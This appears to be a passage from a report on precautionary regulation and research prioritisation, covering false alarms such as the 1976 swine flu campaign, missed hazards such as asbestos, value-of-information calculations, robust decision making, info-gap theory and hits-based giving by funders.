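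Vaccination began in October and reached about 40 million people. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Officials suspended the campaign, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

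The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the government another $100 million. The campaign also diverted resources from other health risks, though it led to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome and a national system for monitoring disease.

### What officials could have known

Hansen and Tickner argue that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously an overreaction, and a rough calculation supports them. The 1968 pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. Assuming the campaign could have prevented a loss that large, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent. If it could have prevented only a quarter of the loss, the threshold was about 14 per cent. Including the local spending and the lawsuits raises the thresholds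 to about 7 and 27 per cent. The calculation ignores inflation, and it counts the pandemic's victims only through their economic cost and the vaccine's victims only through their compensation.

But the evidence for a high probability was thin. The 11-year theory rested on two intervals between epidemics, and counting forward from 1968 gives 1979, not 1976 or 1977. The claim that new strains always caused epidemics could be trusted only if someone would have noticed the strains that didn't, and a strain that infected a few people and disappeared would probably have gone unrecorded. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias when researchers study only populations that collapsed.

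Officials had no realistic way to predict the nerve disease. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 300,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, and one case would not have shown that the vaccine was responsible. The committee member who wanted to store the vaccine did not foresee the disease either, but his general caution would have guarded against it.

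Storing the vaccine would also have let officials decide separately whether to make it and whether to use it. If the alarm was false, making the vaccine would waste money but wouldn't injure anybody. By October about eight months had passed without a second outbreak, including the flu season in the southern hemisphere. A virus as contagious as officials feared would probably have appeared somewhere by then. The decision in March to make the vaccine therefore looks sound, but the decision to start vaccinating in October is harder to defend. Still, many people could have died during a delay if the virus had returned and spread as quickly as influenza did in 1957.

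### Did the method hide false positives?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of counting false alarms but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had done it. In his view, they labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" even though nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, they took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, were real. They also treated deliberately cautious estimates as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

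Hansen and colleagues published a reply the same year. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently. They say they made their reasoning as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the analysis, and that the large number of cases gives them confidence in the main findings. Transparency is a good answer because anyone can now dispute a particular case, but if the criteria are biased, applying them to 88 cases instead of 20 doesn't remove the bias.

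But Cox's objection would reduce the number of real risks more than it would increase the number of false positives. If he is right about half of the 28 real risks, those 14 cases become unresolved unless strong evidence shows they are harmless. The count would then be 14 real risks, 46 unresolved cases and still 4 false positives. It would no longer be evidence that most of the critics' examples were wrong, because most would be unresolved.

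The unresolved cases matter because it is much harder to show that something is harmless than that it is harmful. At the time of the 2013 chapter, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Suppose regulators act on 200 warnings, of which 100 are false. Scientists confirm 80 of the real dangers but disprove only 10 of the false warnings. A reviewer would count 80 real risks, 10 false positives and 110 unresolved cases, and might conclude that false alarms are rare even though half of the warnings were false.

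The definition also leaves out excessive responses to small but real risks. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although a government programme found no known harm to most forests. That damage is good evidence that the danger existed, but it doesn't show whether the measures against it were proportionate.

Even if every classification is correct, 4 out of 88 is the share of the critics' accusations that were right, not the false-positive rate for regulation or for warnings. The list omits needless rules that nobody complained about, and warnings that regulators acted on correctly without controversy. The true share of false alarms could therefore be higher or lower. To estimate it, researchers would need to take a random sample of all the warnings regulators received in, say, 1980, and follow each one whether or not anyone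 acted on it.

Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". The European Environment Agency's reports can't support this comparison, because their editors mostly chose histories of neglected hazards. The Agency's *More or less precaution?* counts only five precautionary actions among the 34 case studies in its two volumes.

### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

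Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the Agency's 2001 report, shows that missing a real hazard can still do great harm. The table gives some of the dates.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warns that asbestos dust injures workers' lungs |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile factories |
| 1918 | American and Canadian insurers are refusing to cover asbestos workers |
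| 1930 | A British government study finds the lung disease asbestosis in 66 per cent of workers employed for 20 years or more |
| 1931 | Britain regulates dust in asbestos factories, but brings only two prosecutions by 1968 |
| 1955 | The epidemiologist Richard Doll finds ten times the expected risk of lung cancer among long-term workers |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa publish evidence linking asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year |
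| 1998–99 | Britain adopts a complete ban and puts it into effect, and the European Union agrees to one |

By the time of the report, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the next 35 years. A study for the Dutch branch of Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands. One miss of this size could outweigh many false alarms like the swine flu campaign, though most misses are probably much smaller.

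Asbestos diseases take between 10 and 40 years to appear, which made the danger easy to dismiss. By the time workers fell ill, their factories had usually reduced the dust, so managers could say the problem was in the past, and nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. Workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners at the company's annual party, overlooking colleagues who had died of asbestos disease.

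Deane's evidence was a good reason to improve ventilation and to survey workers' health, which Gee and Greenberg say was possible at the time. It doesn't mean that Britain should have banned asbestos in 1898, because the evidence was about dusty factories, and asbestos insulation and brake linings saved some lives. In 1906 the London doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years and said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine, although doing so would have cost very little.

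Much the same happened with BSE, or "mad cow disease", which vets identified in British cattle in 1986. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* notes that the government cited the lack of evidence that cows could pass the disease to their calves, but did not start researching this until 1989. The research eventually showed that cows could.

### The cost of studying a false alarm

Hansen and colleagues excluded decisions merely to study a risk, which are most of the decisions research funders make. Their results therefore don't show how often funders pursue false positives. A funder's losses also differ from those of the swine flu campaign, because studying a harmless substance rarely injures anyone. The main loss is the other research that could have used the same people and money.

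The supposed link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, was a false positive for research even though regulators never restricted the vaccine. It began with a 1998 paper on 12 children. Large studies in several countries found no link, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. The studies were probably worth doing, because frightened parents in Britain had begun to refuse the vaccine, but they took up time that specialists could have spent on other possible causes of autism. The case also shows that publishing a false lead can do harm even when governments don't act on it.

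Poor studies make a false alarm take more research to settle. When American regulators reviewed over 400 toxicological studies relevant to irradiated food, they judged only five good enough to support its safety on their own. That judgement is a little unfair, because the reviewers applied 1980 standards to older work. Even so, a few larger and better-designed experiments might have settled the question sooner and freed laboratories for other research.

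People arguing for caution can easily overlook these costs. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say that the view that cautious risk estimates protect people rests partly on the assumption that there are no significant opportunity costs. How much other research a false lead displaces depends on where the money comes from. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Union spent about 3 per cent of its €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on their possible hazards. Doubling that share would have reduced the rest of the budget by only about 3 per cent. But if the hazards budget is fixed, each study of a harmless product may displace a study of a dangerous one. A funder could begin to measure this loss by recording the best proposal it rejected each time it funded a study, and later checking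 which of the two had mattered more.

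## Which candidate should be studied first, and what if nobody can give probabilities?

A funder should usually begin with the study whose result is most likely to prevent a serious mistake, given what the study costs. This may not be the candidate with the strongest signal, because once the evidence is strong enough to act on, another study wouldn't change the decision. When nobody can give a probability, a funder can still compare how badly each option could turn out, or test its plans against many possible futures. These methods need fewer forecasts, but somebody still has to decide which futures to consider and what counts as failure.

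### What is a study worth?

The *value of information* is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if we learn something before making it. Suppose a water company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new pipe coating releases a harmful chemical. If it does and the company ignores it, the damage will cost £1,000,000. Replacing the coating now would cost £100,000 and prevent all the damage. Ignoring the coating has an expected cost of 0.05 × £1,000,000, or £50,000, which is less than the cost of replacing it, so on present evidence the company should leave it alone.

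If the company could find out for certain whether the coating was harmful, it would replace it only if it was, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 50 − 5 = 45. No real study of the question can be worth more than this, as the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* explains.

Suppose a laboratory offers a study that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the coating is harmful. The company would replace the coating after a positive result and keep it after a negative one.

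| Coating | Study result | Probability | Cost to the company | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Positive | 4.5% | 100 | 4.5 |
| Harmful | Negative | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Harmless | Positive | 9.5% | 100 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | Negative | 85.5% | 0 | 0 |

The study lowers the expected cost from 50 to 19, so it is worth 31. The probability of a positive result is 14 per cent, and 9.5 points of that come from harmless coatings, so about 68 per cent of positive results are false. The study is still valuable because replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 10 per cent, and a positive result raises that chance from 5 to 32 per cent.

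A study that was right 70 per cent of the time would be worth only 3, and one that was right less than about 68 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because even a positive result would leave the chance of harm below 10 per cent. Above about 68 per cent, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 1.4 to the study's value, so if the laboratory offered to raise its accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, the company should pay at most 7 more.

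*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) calls the 45 the expected value of perfect information and the 31 the expected value of sample information. A study is worth doing if its expected value of sample information exceeds its cost, and the best study size is the one that makes this difference largest. For models with several uncertain inputs, the guide also defines the expected value of *partial* perfect information, which is the value of learning one input exactly while the others stay uncertain. Comparing this value across inputs shows which one is most worth researching.

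### Why the strongest signal can wait

Suppose the evidence of harm had been much stronger, and the company had put the chance of harm at 60 per cent. Keeping the coating would then cost 600 on average, so the company should replace it. A negative result from the same study would lower the chance of harm to about 14 per cent, still above the 10 per cent threshold for replacing the coating. The company would replace the coating whatever the laboratory found, so the study would be worth nothing.

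| Chance that the coating is harmful | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the 90% study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ignore | 9 | 0 |
| 5% | Ignore | 45 | 31 |
| 10% | Either | 90 | 72 |
| 30% | Replace | 70 | 36 |
| 60% | Replace | 40 | 0 |

The study is most valuable at 10 per cent, where the company has no reason to prefer either choice. It has some value between about 1.2 and 50 per cent. Outside that range, the laboratory isn't accurate enough for its result to change a sensible company's choice.

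The earlier advice to a water agency that could afford only 20 studies was to pick the compounds most likely to be harmful. The advice here is different because the company can replace its coating today, while the agency could not protect anyone without studying a compound first. A funder should therefore ask what people could do about a candidate without further research. If they could already take a cheap and effective precaution, a strong signal is a reason to take it.

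A candidate with a 60 per cent chance of being harmful may still deserve a different study. A test that was right 95 per cent of the time would be worth 11, because a negative result would bring the chance of harm down to about 7 per cent. Research on the precaution itself could be worth more, because the company would save 50 if engineers found a way to replace the coating for half the price.

The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If a harmful coating caused a loss of only 300 instead of 1,000, the 90 per cent study would be worthless at a 5 per cent chance of harm, because even a positive result would not justify replacement. Suppose another hazard had only a 2 per cent chance of being real, but the loss and the cost of the precaution were both ten times those in the original coating example. The same kind of study would be worth 64, more than twice as much as in that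 example. Of the hazards at 60, 5 and 2 per cent, the 2 per cent hazard therefore has the most valuable study, although its signal is the weakest.

The order also depends on what each study costs. If studying the larger hazard cost 20 and studying the coating cost 5, the coating study would return about 6 per unit spent and the larger hazard study about 3. A funder that could afford both should fund both, since each is worth more than it costs. A funder with only 5 to spend could fund only the coating study.

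### What the calculation leaves out

A study has no value if nobody acts on it. If there is an even chance that the company's board will respond to a positive result, the study's value halves to about 15.5. A study can also be worth much more than a single example suggests, because it may inform many decisions. Jackson and colleagues advise multiplying the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in future, and testing different figures for that number because it is uncertain.

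A value-of-information calculation leaves out the benefit of results that would help with decisions nobody has thought of yet. Early work on an unfamiliar compound may be useful mainly because it helps researchers decide what to ask next. A funder who counted only the decisions it could already list would favour familiar problems. The method is therefore a better guide to later stages of research than to early work on something unfamiliar.

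Asking what a result would change can redirect research that looks obviously useful. Jackson and colleagues use a simplified model of strokes caused by air pollution, in which about 18,500 people have a stroke each year. If traffic emitted half as much fine-particle pollution, the model predicts between 118 and 806 fewer strokes a year. The range is wide partly because traffic's share of the pollution could be anywhere from 17 to 64 per cent. Suppose a city would restrict traffic if it expected to prevent at least 50 strokes a year. Even the low estimate is above that, so the city should go ahead, and measuring traffic's share more precisely would be worth very little to its decision. If the city required 400, the same measurement could easily change its decision.

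Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, recommend the method to people who fund medical research. They report that most priorities came from discussions among experts and officials, which tend to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, had promoted value of information for over a decade, but institutions commissioning research had used it much less.

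The method needs a probability distribution for every uncertain input, and faster software does not supply one. For research under deep uncertainty, Minelli and Baio are therefore too optimistic when they say there were "no real barriers to wider uptake" because free software had made the calculations fast. They acknowledge that modelling choices can also change the answer. For example, research on the cost of lost working days may be urgent under a model that counts that cost, but it will have no value under one that counts only the health service's costs.

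### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Many funders need something quicker for a list of several hundred candidates. Grant-makers such as Open Philanthropy have used three criteria: how much good it would do to solve a problem (*importance*), how few resources other people already devote to it (*neglectedness*), and how much progress extra resources would bring (*tractability*). One common version defines them so that they multiply to give the benefit of an extra pound:

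- importance = benefit for each 1 per cent of the problem solved;
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved for each 1 per cent increase in resources;
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources from an extra pound.

Suppose that solving the problem of a new fish parasite would be worth £200 million, or £2 million for each 1 per cent solved. Other funders already spend £1 million a year on it, so an extra £10,000 is a 1 per cent increase. A specialist thinks each such increase would solve 0.05 per cent of the problem, which is worth £100,000. The benefit is therefore about £10 for each extra pound.

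The criteria correct some common mistakes, such as overlooking that a huge problem may be a poor target if thousands of people already work on it or nobody knows how to make progress. But each of the three figures may be a guess, and multiplying guesses compounds their errors. Suppose the specialist is 90 per cent confident that each figure is within a factor of ten of the truth. If the three errors are independent, the 90 per cent range for the product runs from roughly 19 pence to £540 for each pound, a factor of about 54 in each direction.

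With errors of this size, small differences in the ranking mean very little. If one candidate scores ten times as high as another, and the funder knows nothing else about them, there is only about a 75 per cent chance that it is really better. The top of a long list is also likely to contain overestimated candidates. If the true differences between candidates are about as large as the errors, one that scores 100 times as high as a typical candidate is probably only about ten times as good.

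Funders can make the ranking worse by scoring each criterion from 0 to 5 and adding the scores. A candidate with 5 for importance, 5 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability gets 10 points and beats one with 3 for each, which gets 9. But if research can make no progress on a problem, money spent on it achieves nothing. Adding works only if each extra point stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as much, and no finite score on that scale could represent a hopeless problem.

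Neglectedness is the hardest of the three to interpret. A field may be empty because nobody has noticed it, or because several good researchers tried it and gave up. Before treating an empty field as an opportunity, a funder could ask specialists whether they ever considered working on it and why they didn't.

The three criteria also describe whole problems, but a funder has to choose particular studies. Minelli and Baio similarly argue that ranking diseases by burden helps to find neglected areas but not to decide what research to do within them. A sensible compromise is to use rough scores to discard candidates that look poor even on generous assumptions, then estimate the value of information for the few dozen that remain. The second step also relies on guesses, but they are easier to challenge because people have to specify a decision and a possible result.

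### Choosing without a probability

Suppose the water company's advisers can't agree on any probability that the coating is harmful. They could instead compare the options by *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the same circumstances. Under the *minimax regret* rule, they would choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

The company can wait, replace the coating now, or pay 5 for the study and follow its result. If the coating is harmful, the company pays 5 for the study and has a 90 per cent chance of paying 100 to replace it and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000, for an average cost of 195. If the coating is harmless, the company pays 5 for the study and has a 10 per cent chance of paying 100 to replace it, for an average cost of 15. With perfect foresight, the company would pay 100 if the coating was harmful and nothing if it wasn't.

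| | Expected cost if harmful | Expected cost if harmless | Expected regret if harmful | Expected regret if harmless | Maximum expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Replace now | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Follow the study | 195 | 15 | 95 | 15 | 95 |

Minimax regret therefore favours the study, and the company does not need to estimate how likely the coating is to be harmful. But the margin is narrow, and the calculation assumes that the company knows how often the study is wrong. If the study detected only 89 per cent of harmful coatings, its maximum expected regret would be 104, and immediate replacement would be the better choice. If the laboratory has tested its method on hundreds of known chemicals, 90 per cent is a reasonable figure. For a new kind of hazard, the study's accuracy may be as uncertain as the hazard itself.

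Other rules that avoid probabilities give a different answer. A company that minimised its worst expected cost would replace the coating now, because the expected cost of replacement is at most 100, compared with 195 for the study. Treating both possibilities as equally likely also favours replacement, though only by 100 to 105. Choosing a rule is partly a decision about how cautious to be, which the company can't make by calculation alone.

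Oddly, an option nobody chooses can also change the result under minimax regret. Suppose the company discovers that it could force the manufacturer to recall the coating. This would cost the company 20 if the coating was harmful, since the manufacturer would have to pay for most of it, but 200 if it was harmless, since the manufacturer could claim compensation. The best possible cost for a harmful coating falls from 100 to 20, so the study's maximum regret rises from 95 to 175. The maximum regret for replacement stays at 100, and for the recall it is 200. Minimax regret now favours replacing the coating without a study, although the costs of studying and replacing haven't changed and the company doesn't intend to order a recall.

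For these reasons, minimax regret is probably more useful as a check than as a final rule. It quickly shows that waiting could turn out nine times as badly as either alternative, but the difference between 95 and 100 is too small to decide between those two.

### Testing plans against many futures

The company's problem has only two possible states of the world, but real plans often depend on a dozen uncertain quantities, with too many combinations to list by hand. *Robust decision making*, a method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to search the combinations for the ones that would make a plan fail.

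The method grew out of an argument about military simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet spent weeks sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict how the war would go. The modellers refused, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) similarly argues that computers can help people make better decisions without making better predictions.

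An analysis has four main steps, which the analysts usually repeat several times:

1. The people responsible propose one or more plans, and say what would count as success.
2. Analysts run a model of each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, with different values for everything uncertain.
3. They look for the conditions that best separate the futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds.
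4. Everyone uses those conditions to revise the plan or propose a better one, and the analysts test it again.

People can often describe what would cause a failure with more confidence than they can forecast whether it will happen. *Navigating the Unknown* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) gives the example of a coastal structure. Engineers may be able to say how much sea-level rise would make it stop working, even if nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

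Analysts can keep searching for counterexamples after they have reached a conclusion. An early study of climate policy compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 simulated futures. Using both was usually better unless climate damage was small or new technologies would spread easily without help. The analysts had based this conclusion on 6 of the model's 30 uncertain inputs, so they had a computer vary the other 24 to look for futures that contradicted it. The computer found none, which is reassuring about those inputs, but the search could not test the effects of processes that the model left out.

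### A water plan for southern California

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes an application for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies a fast-growing area of southern California. In 2005 the agency got slightly more than half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports, and about 1 per cent from recycling. It planned to use 75 per cent more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The agency was confident that this plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but had not considered how climate change might affect it.

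Climate scientists combined 21 models and concluded that by 2030 the region's summers would be between 0.1 and 2°C warmer. Winter rain and snow might increase by about 10 per cent, but were more likely to decrease, by up to 20 per cent. RAND's researchers varied the climate along with other uncertain quantities, such as the cost of imported water and how quickly the agency could expand recycling. They then calculated the cost of supplying water over 35 years, including the cost of any shortages.

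A result counted as unacceptable if the total cost was above $3.75 billion, about 20 per cent more than the agency would expect to pay if all its planning assumptions were correct. The current plan exceeded this limit in nearly 120 of 200 scenarios. High costs were likely only when a sharp drop in rainfall coincided with a large climate-driven reduction in imports and less rain soaking into the groundwater basin.

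The researchers compared the current plan with eight alternatives. Some added measures immediately, such as capturing more storm water, and made no changes after that. Others also allowed the agency to add measures later if supplies became tight.

| Plan | Scenarios costing more than $3.75 billion, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Current plan, never changed | Nearly 120 |
| Current plan, with later additions if supplies become tight | About 30 |
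| Current plan, with every extra measure added immediately | Almost none |

The current plan failed in 60 per cent of these 200 scenarios, but that figure is not its probability of failing. The researchers ran the scenarios only for futures in which rainfall declined, and chose them to cover the possibilities efficiently, without weighting them by likelihood. Counting failures also treats a $3.76 billion scenario as just as bad as a $5.3 billion one, so a different cost limit might have changed the comparison.

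The agency's choice was easier than most. It expected many local measures, such as using water more efficiently, to become cheaper than imports, so acting early would reduce its costs as well as its risks. RAND noted that the most ambitious plan might still take too much staff time and political effort. The agency used the results to explain its plans to partners and the public, which shows that it found the analysis useful. But nobody can tell from the 2008 results whether the analysis led to better decisions than an ordinary forecast would have.

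Looking only for droughts would also have missed futures in which the agency spent money preparing for a shortage that never came. Uncertain Futures, a website that collects examples of these methods, reports that the same project found that the plan would produce more water than people needed in some wet futures where recycling succeeded.

A research funder may find the list of conditions under which a plan fails to be the most useful result. In the Inland Empire, the plan became expensive only when three conditions occurred together, so evidence against any one of them would make it look much safer. A study of how rain soaks into the basin could therefore be worth more than a better forecast of something that had little effect on whether the plan failed. If studies of the three conditions would be equally conclusive, it makes sense to start with the cheapest or fastest. A funder can find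 promising research questions this way before anyone agrees on the probabilities.

### Adaptive plans and signposts

The middle row of the table is an *adaptive plan*, which specifies what to do now, which indicators (called *signposts*) to watch, and what to do if they change. The Inland Empire's signpost was its supply reserve, the water available minus the water people wanted, averaged over five years. If this average fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and promote more efficient use. In the simulations, this one rule prevented about three-quarters of the failures.

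Planners can find signposts by listing the assumptions that would ruin a plan if wrong, then asking which could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of those, they can look for a way to make failure less likely, a way to limit the damage, and an early sign that the assumption is failing. For example, a funder studying an unfamiliar river compound might assume that only one factory uses it. The signpost could be a second factory's permit application, and the funder could respond by starting tests it had already designed.

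A good signpost has to be both reliable and early, but these aims often conflict. Averaging over five years stops the agency from reacting to a single dry winter, but it also delays the response to a real change. Suppose the reserve suddenly drops from 100 units to 50 and stays there, and the plan sets the limit at 70. The five-year average will be 90 after one year, then 80, 70 and 60, so it won't fall below the limit until the fourth year. If the new storm-water basins take another three years to build, the agency will have been short of water for seven years.

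Signposts also have to change before the damage is done. Deaths from asbestos would have been a poor signpost because they came decades after exposure. Dust levels in the factories would have been much better, since inspectors could have measured them straight away. When no early sign exists and the harm is irreversible, an adaptive plan has little advantage over one that takes precautions from the start.

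The results for the Inland Empire may also make waiting look better than it is, because the simulated agency always acted when the reserve reached the limit. Real officials may delay, arguing that next winter will be wetter. Agreeing in advance on the measurement, the limit and the response makes a delay easier for others to notice, though it won't force anyone to act.

### How wrong can the best estimate be?

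The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory*, which starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. The further off the estimate could be before an option fell short of that minimum, the more robust the option is.

The water company's best estimate of the chance of harm was 5 per cent. This table shows how many percentage points too low that estimate could be before each option's expected cost exceeded the company's limit.

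| | Expected cost must be at most 80 | Expected cost must be at most 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 points | 7 points |
| Replace now | Never meets the limit | Any error |
| Follow the study | 31 points | 53 points |

If the company can't afford an expected cost above 80, following the study is the most robust option. If it can afford 120, immediate replacement is better, because it stays within that limit however likely the coating is to be harmful. The calculation shows how much more the company must be willing to spend for that security. People have applied the same method to problems from designing buildings to protecting a rare Australian parrot.

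The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory searches only around the estimate, although under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best guess is 5. One plan works only if the true value is below 10, and another fails only if it is between 8 and 9. Info-gap theory ranks the first plan higher because it can tolerate an error of 5 in either direction, while the second can tolerate only 3. Yet the first plan fails across 90 per cent of the range, and the second across 1 per cent.

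Defenders reply that the estimate is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be before a plan fails. They also argue that searching the whole range for the worst case is often impractical, because there may be no limit to how bad things could get. This reply is convincing when the estimate comes from relevant data and is unlikely to be very far off, as with the strength of a steel beam. The reply is much weaker when the "best estimate" for a research candidate is one reviewer's guess. In that case, a funder should test options across the whole range, as robust decision making tries to do.

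### Do scenarios hide probabilities?

Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think that people who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. They base this partly on a mathematical result. Under fairly general conditions, any decision rule that isn't clearly worse than some other rule will make the same choices as one based on probabilities. In the coating example, following the study has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of harm is between about 1.8 and 47 per cent. A company that pays for the study is therefore acting as if the probability were in that range, even if it says it doesn't know the probability.

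They also argue that choosing scenarios has the same effect as assigning probabilities, except that nobody has to defend the choice. Suppose one water plan fails in 60 per cent of dry futures but never in wet ones, and a second fails in 10 per cent of dry futures and 40 per cent of wet ones. If analysts test both plans in 100 dry and 100 wet futures, the first fails 60 times and the second 50 times. If they use 100 dry and 200 wet futures, the first still fails 60 times but the second fails 90 times. Which plan looks better depends on how many wet futures the analysts include. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

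This is a serious objection to choosing a plan by counting its failures. The main reply is that analysts should look first at the conditions in which each plan fails, and only then at the counts. In this example, the second plan is less likely to fail if the chance of a dry future is above about 44 per cent, however many futures of each kind the analysts run. Analysts can also repeat the comparison with several sets of probabilities and report whether the same plan wins under all of them. They then bring in the probabilities last, so people can see how much depends on them.

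Stating a single probability too early has its own drawbacks. If a group cannot agree on one, somebody has to impose a figure, and opponents of a policy can attack the forecast without discussing whether the policy would work. Averaging the group's figures is often better than ignoring them, as a Bayesian could argue, but the average hides whether the disagreement matters.

Both sides can agree to work out the probability at which the decision would change before arguing about what the probability is. For the company, the study is worth its price if the chance of harm is above about 2 per cent. Two advisers who put the chance at 3 and 40 per cent should therefore both want the study, despite their large disagreement. Advisers who say 0.5 and 10 per cent are closer together but should choose differently, and they need only settle whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

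## Should funders back many long shots, or choose some by lot?

Funders can reasonably back projects that will probably fail, as long as the rare successes would be valuable enough to cover the cost of the failures and the projects don't all depend on the same assumption. Allocating a whole budget by lottery is harder to justify, because reviewers' scores help somewhat to predict which projects will do well. But the scores are poor at distinguishing between good applications, so a lottery among the borderline ones probably loses little.

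### The case for hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy set out a policy he called *hits-based giving*. He wrote that the organisation would fund work with more than a 90 per cent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough, because he suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Hits-Based Giving* updates the argument.

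Both versions compare two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so the organisation considers them equally promising.

It gives several reasons to expect the best opportunities to be risky. Ideas with strong evidence and broad appeal have probably attracted money already. Private funders are also freer to take risks than governments, which answer to voters, or companies, which answer to shareholders. Some of philanthropy's biggest successes looked unpromising at first. In the 1950s, for example, Katharine McCormick paid for research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided the subject.

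Karnofsky also thought a compromise between many people would usually be defensible but seldom outstanding, so he wanted the staff who knew a subject best to make most of the decisions. He accepted that outsiders would often think his staff were overconfident and poorly informed, and that the outsiders would sometimes be right.

Coefficient Giving still doesn't require consensus, but it asks staff to forecast each grant's chance of success and checks the forecasts later. It won't fund a project unless it can tell what success would look like. This makes grants easier to judge but could exclude some early work on weak signals, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

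Importance, neglectedness and tractability still guide its choices, but it now says it suspects its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic". It says this can be a practical reason to prefer a safer grant. If the risky grant's real chance of success were 2 per cent instead of 10, it would prevent 100 deaths on average, a fifth as many as the safe one. Few people reading a proposal can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance.

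### How often do the long shots succeed?

Coefficient Giving counts among its successes its support, from 2017, for David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, which was using machine learning to design proteins. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Coefficient Giving also names its funding of campaigns against cages for laying hens. More than 2,700 companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and Coefficient Giving estimates that this improves the lives of over 250 million birds a year.

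It also reports disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a way of spreading a genetic change through wild mosquitoes, have advanced the science but not yet saved anyone from malaria. After the Covid-19 pandemic it paid for campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, but governments never provided most of the funding the campaigns sought. Many of its scientific projects finished without advancing their field much.

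These examples show that risky grants can succeed, but not how often. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford worried that the famous successes might reflect survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that did well. He argued that a funder with poor judgement might do no better than one that chose at random.

Hurford proposed a test in which researchers would take 40 grants from ten large funders of foreign aid, five known for taking risks and five for following evidence. Judges would then rank the grants without knowing who had made them. He offered to pay someone to run the test, but in August 2017 he reported that it was not feasible in that form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and existing records usually began after 2000.

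A funder with complete records would still need many grants to learn whether its estimates were right. Suppose it makes 20 grants and believes each has a 10 per cent chance of success, but the real chance might be only 2 per cent.

| Successes among 20 grants | Probability if each has a 10% chance | Probability if each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 67% |
| Exactly one | 27% | 27% |
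| Two or more | 61% | 6% |

Exactly one success is equally likely in both cases, so the funder couldn't use it to judge which estimate was right. After 100 grants, the funder would expect ten successes in one case and two in the other, so the cases would be much easier to tell apart.

### When projects fail together

The figures in the table assume that the projects are independent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, a funder would need 29 such projects, or about 300 if each had only a 1 per cent chance.

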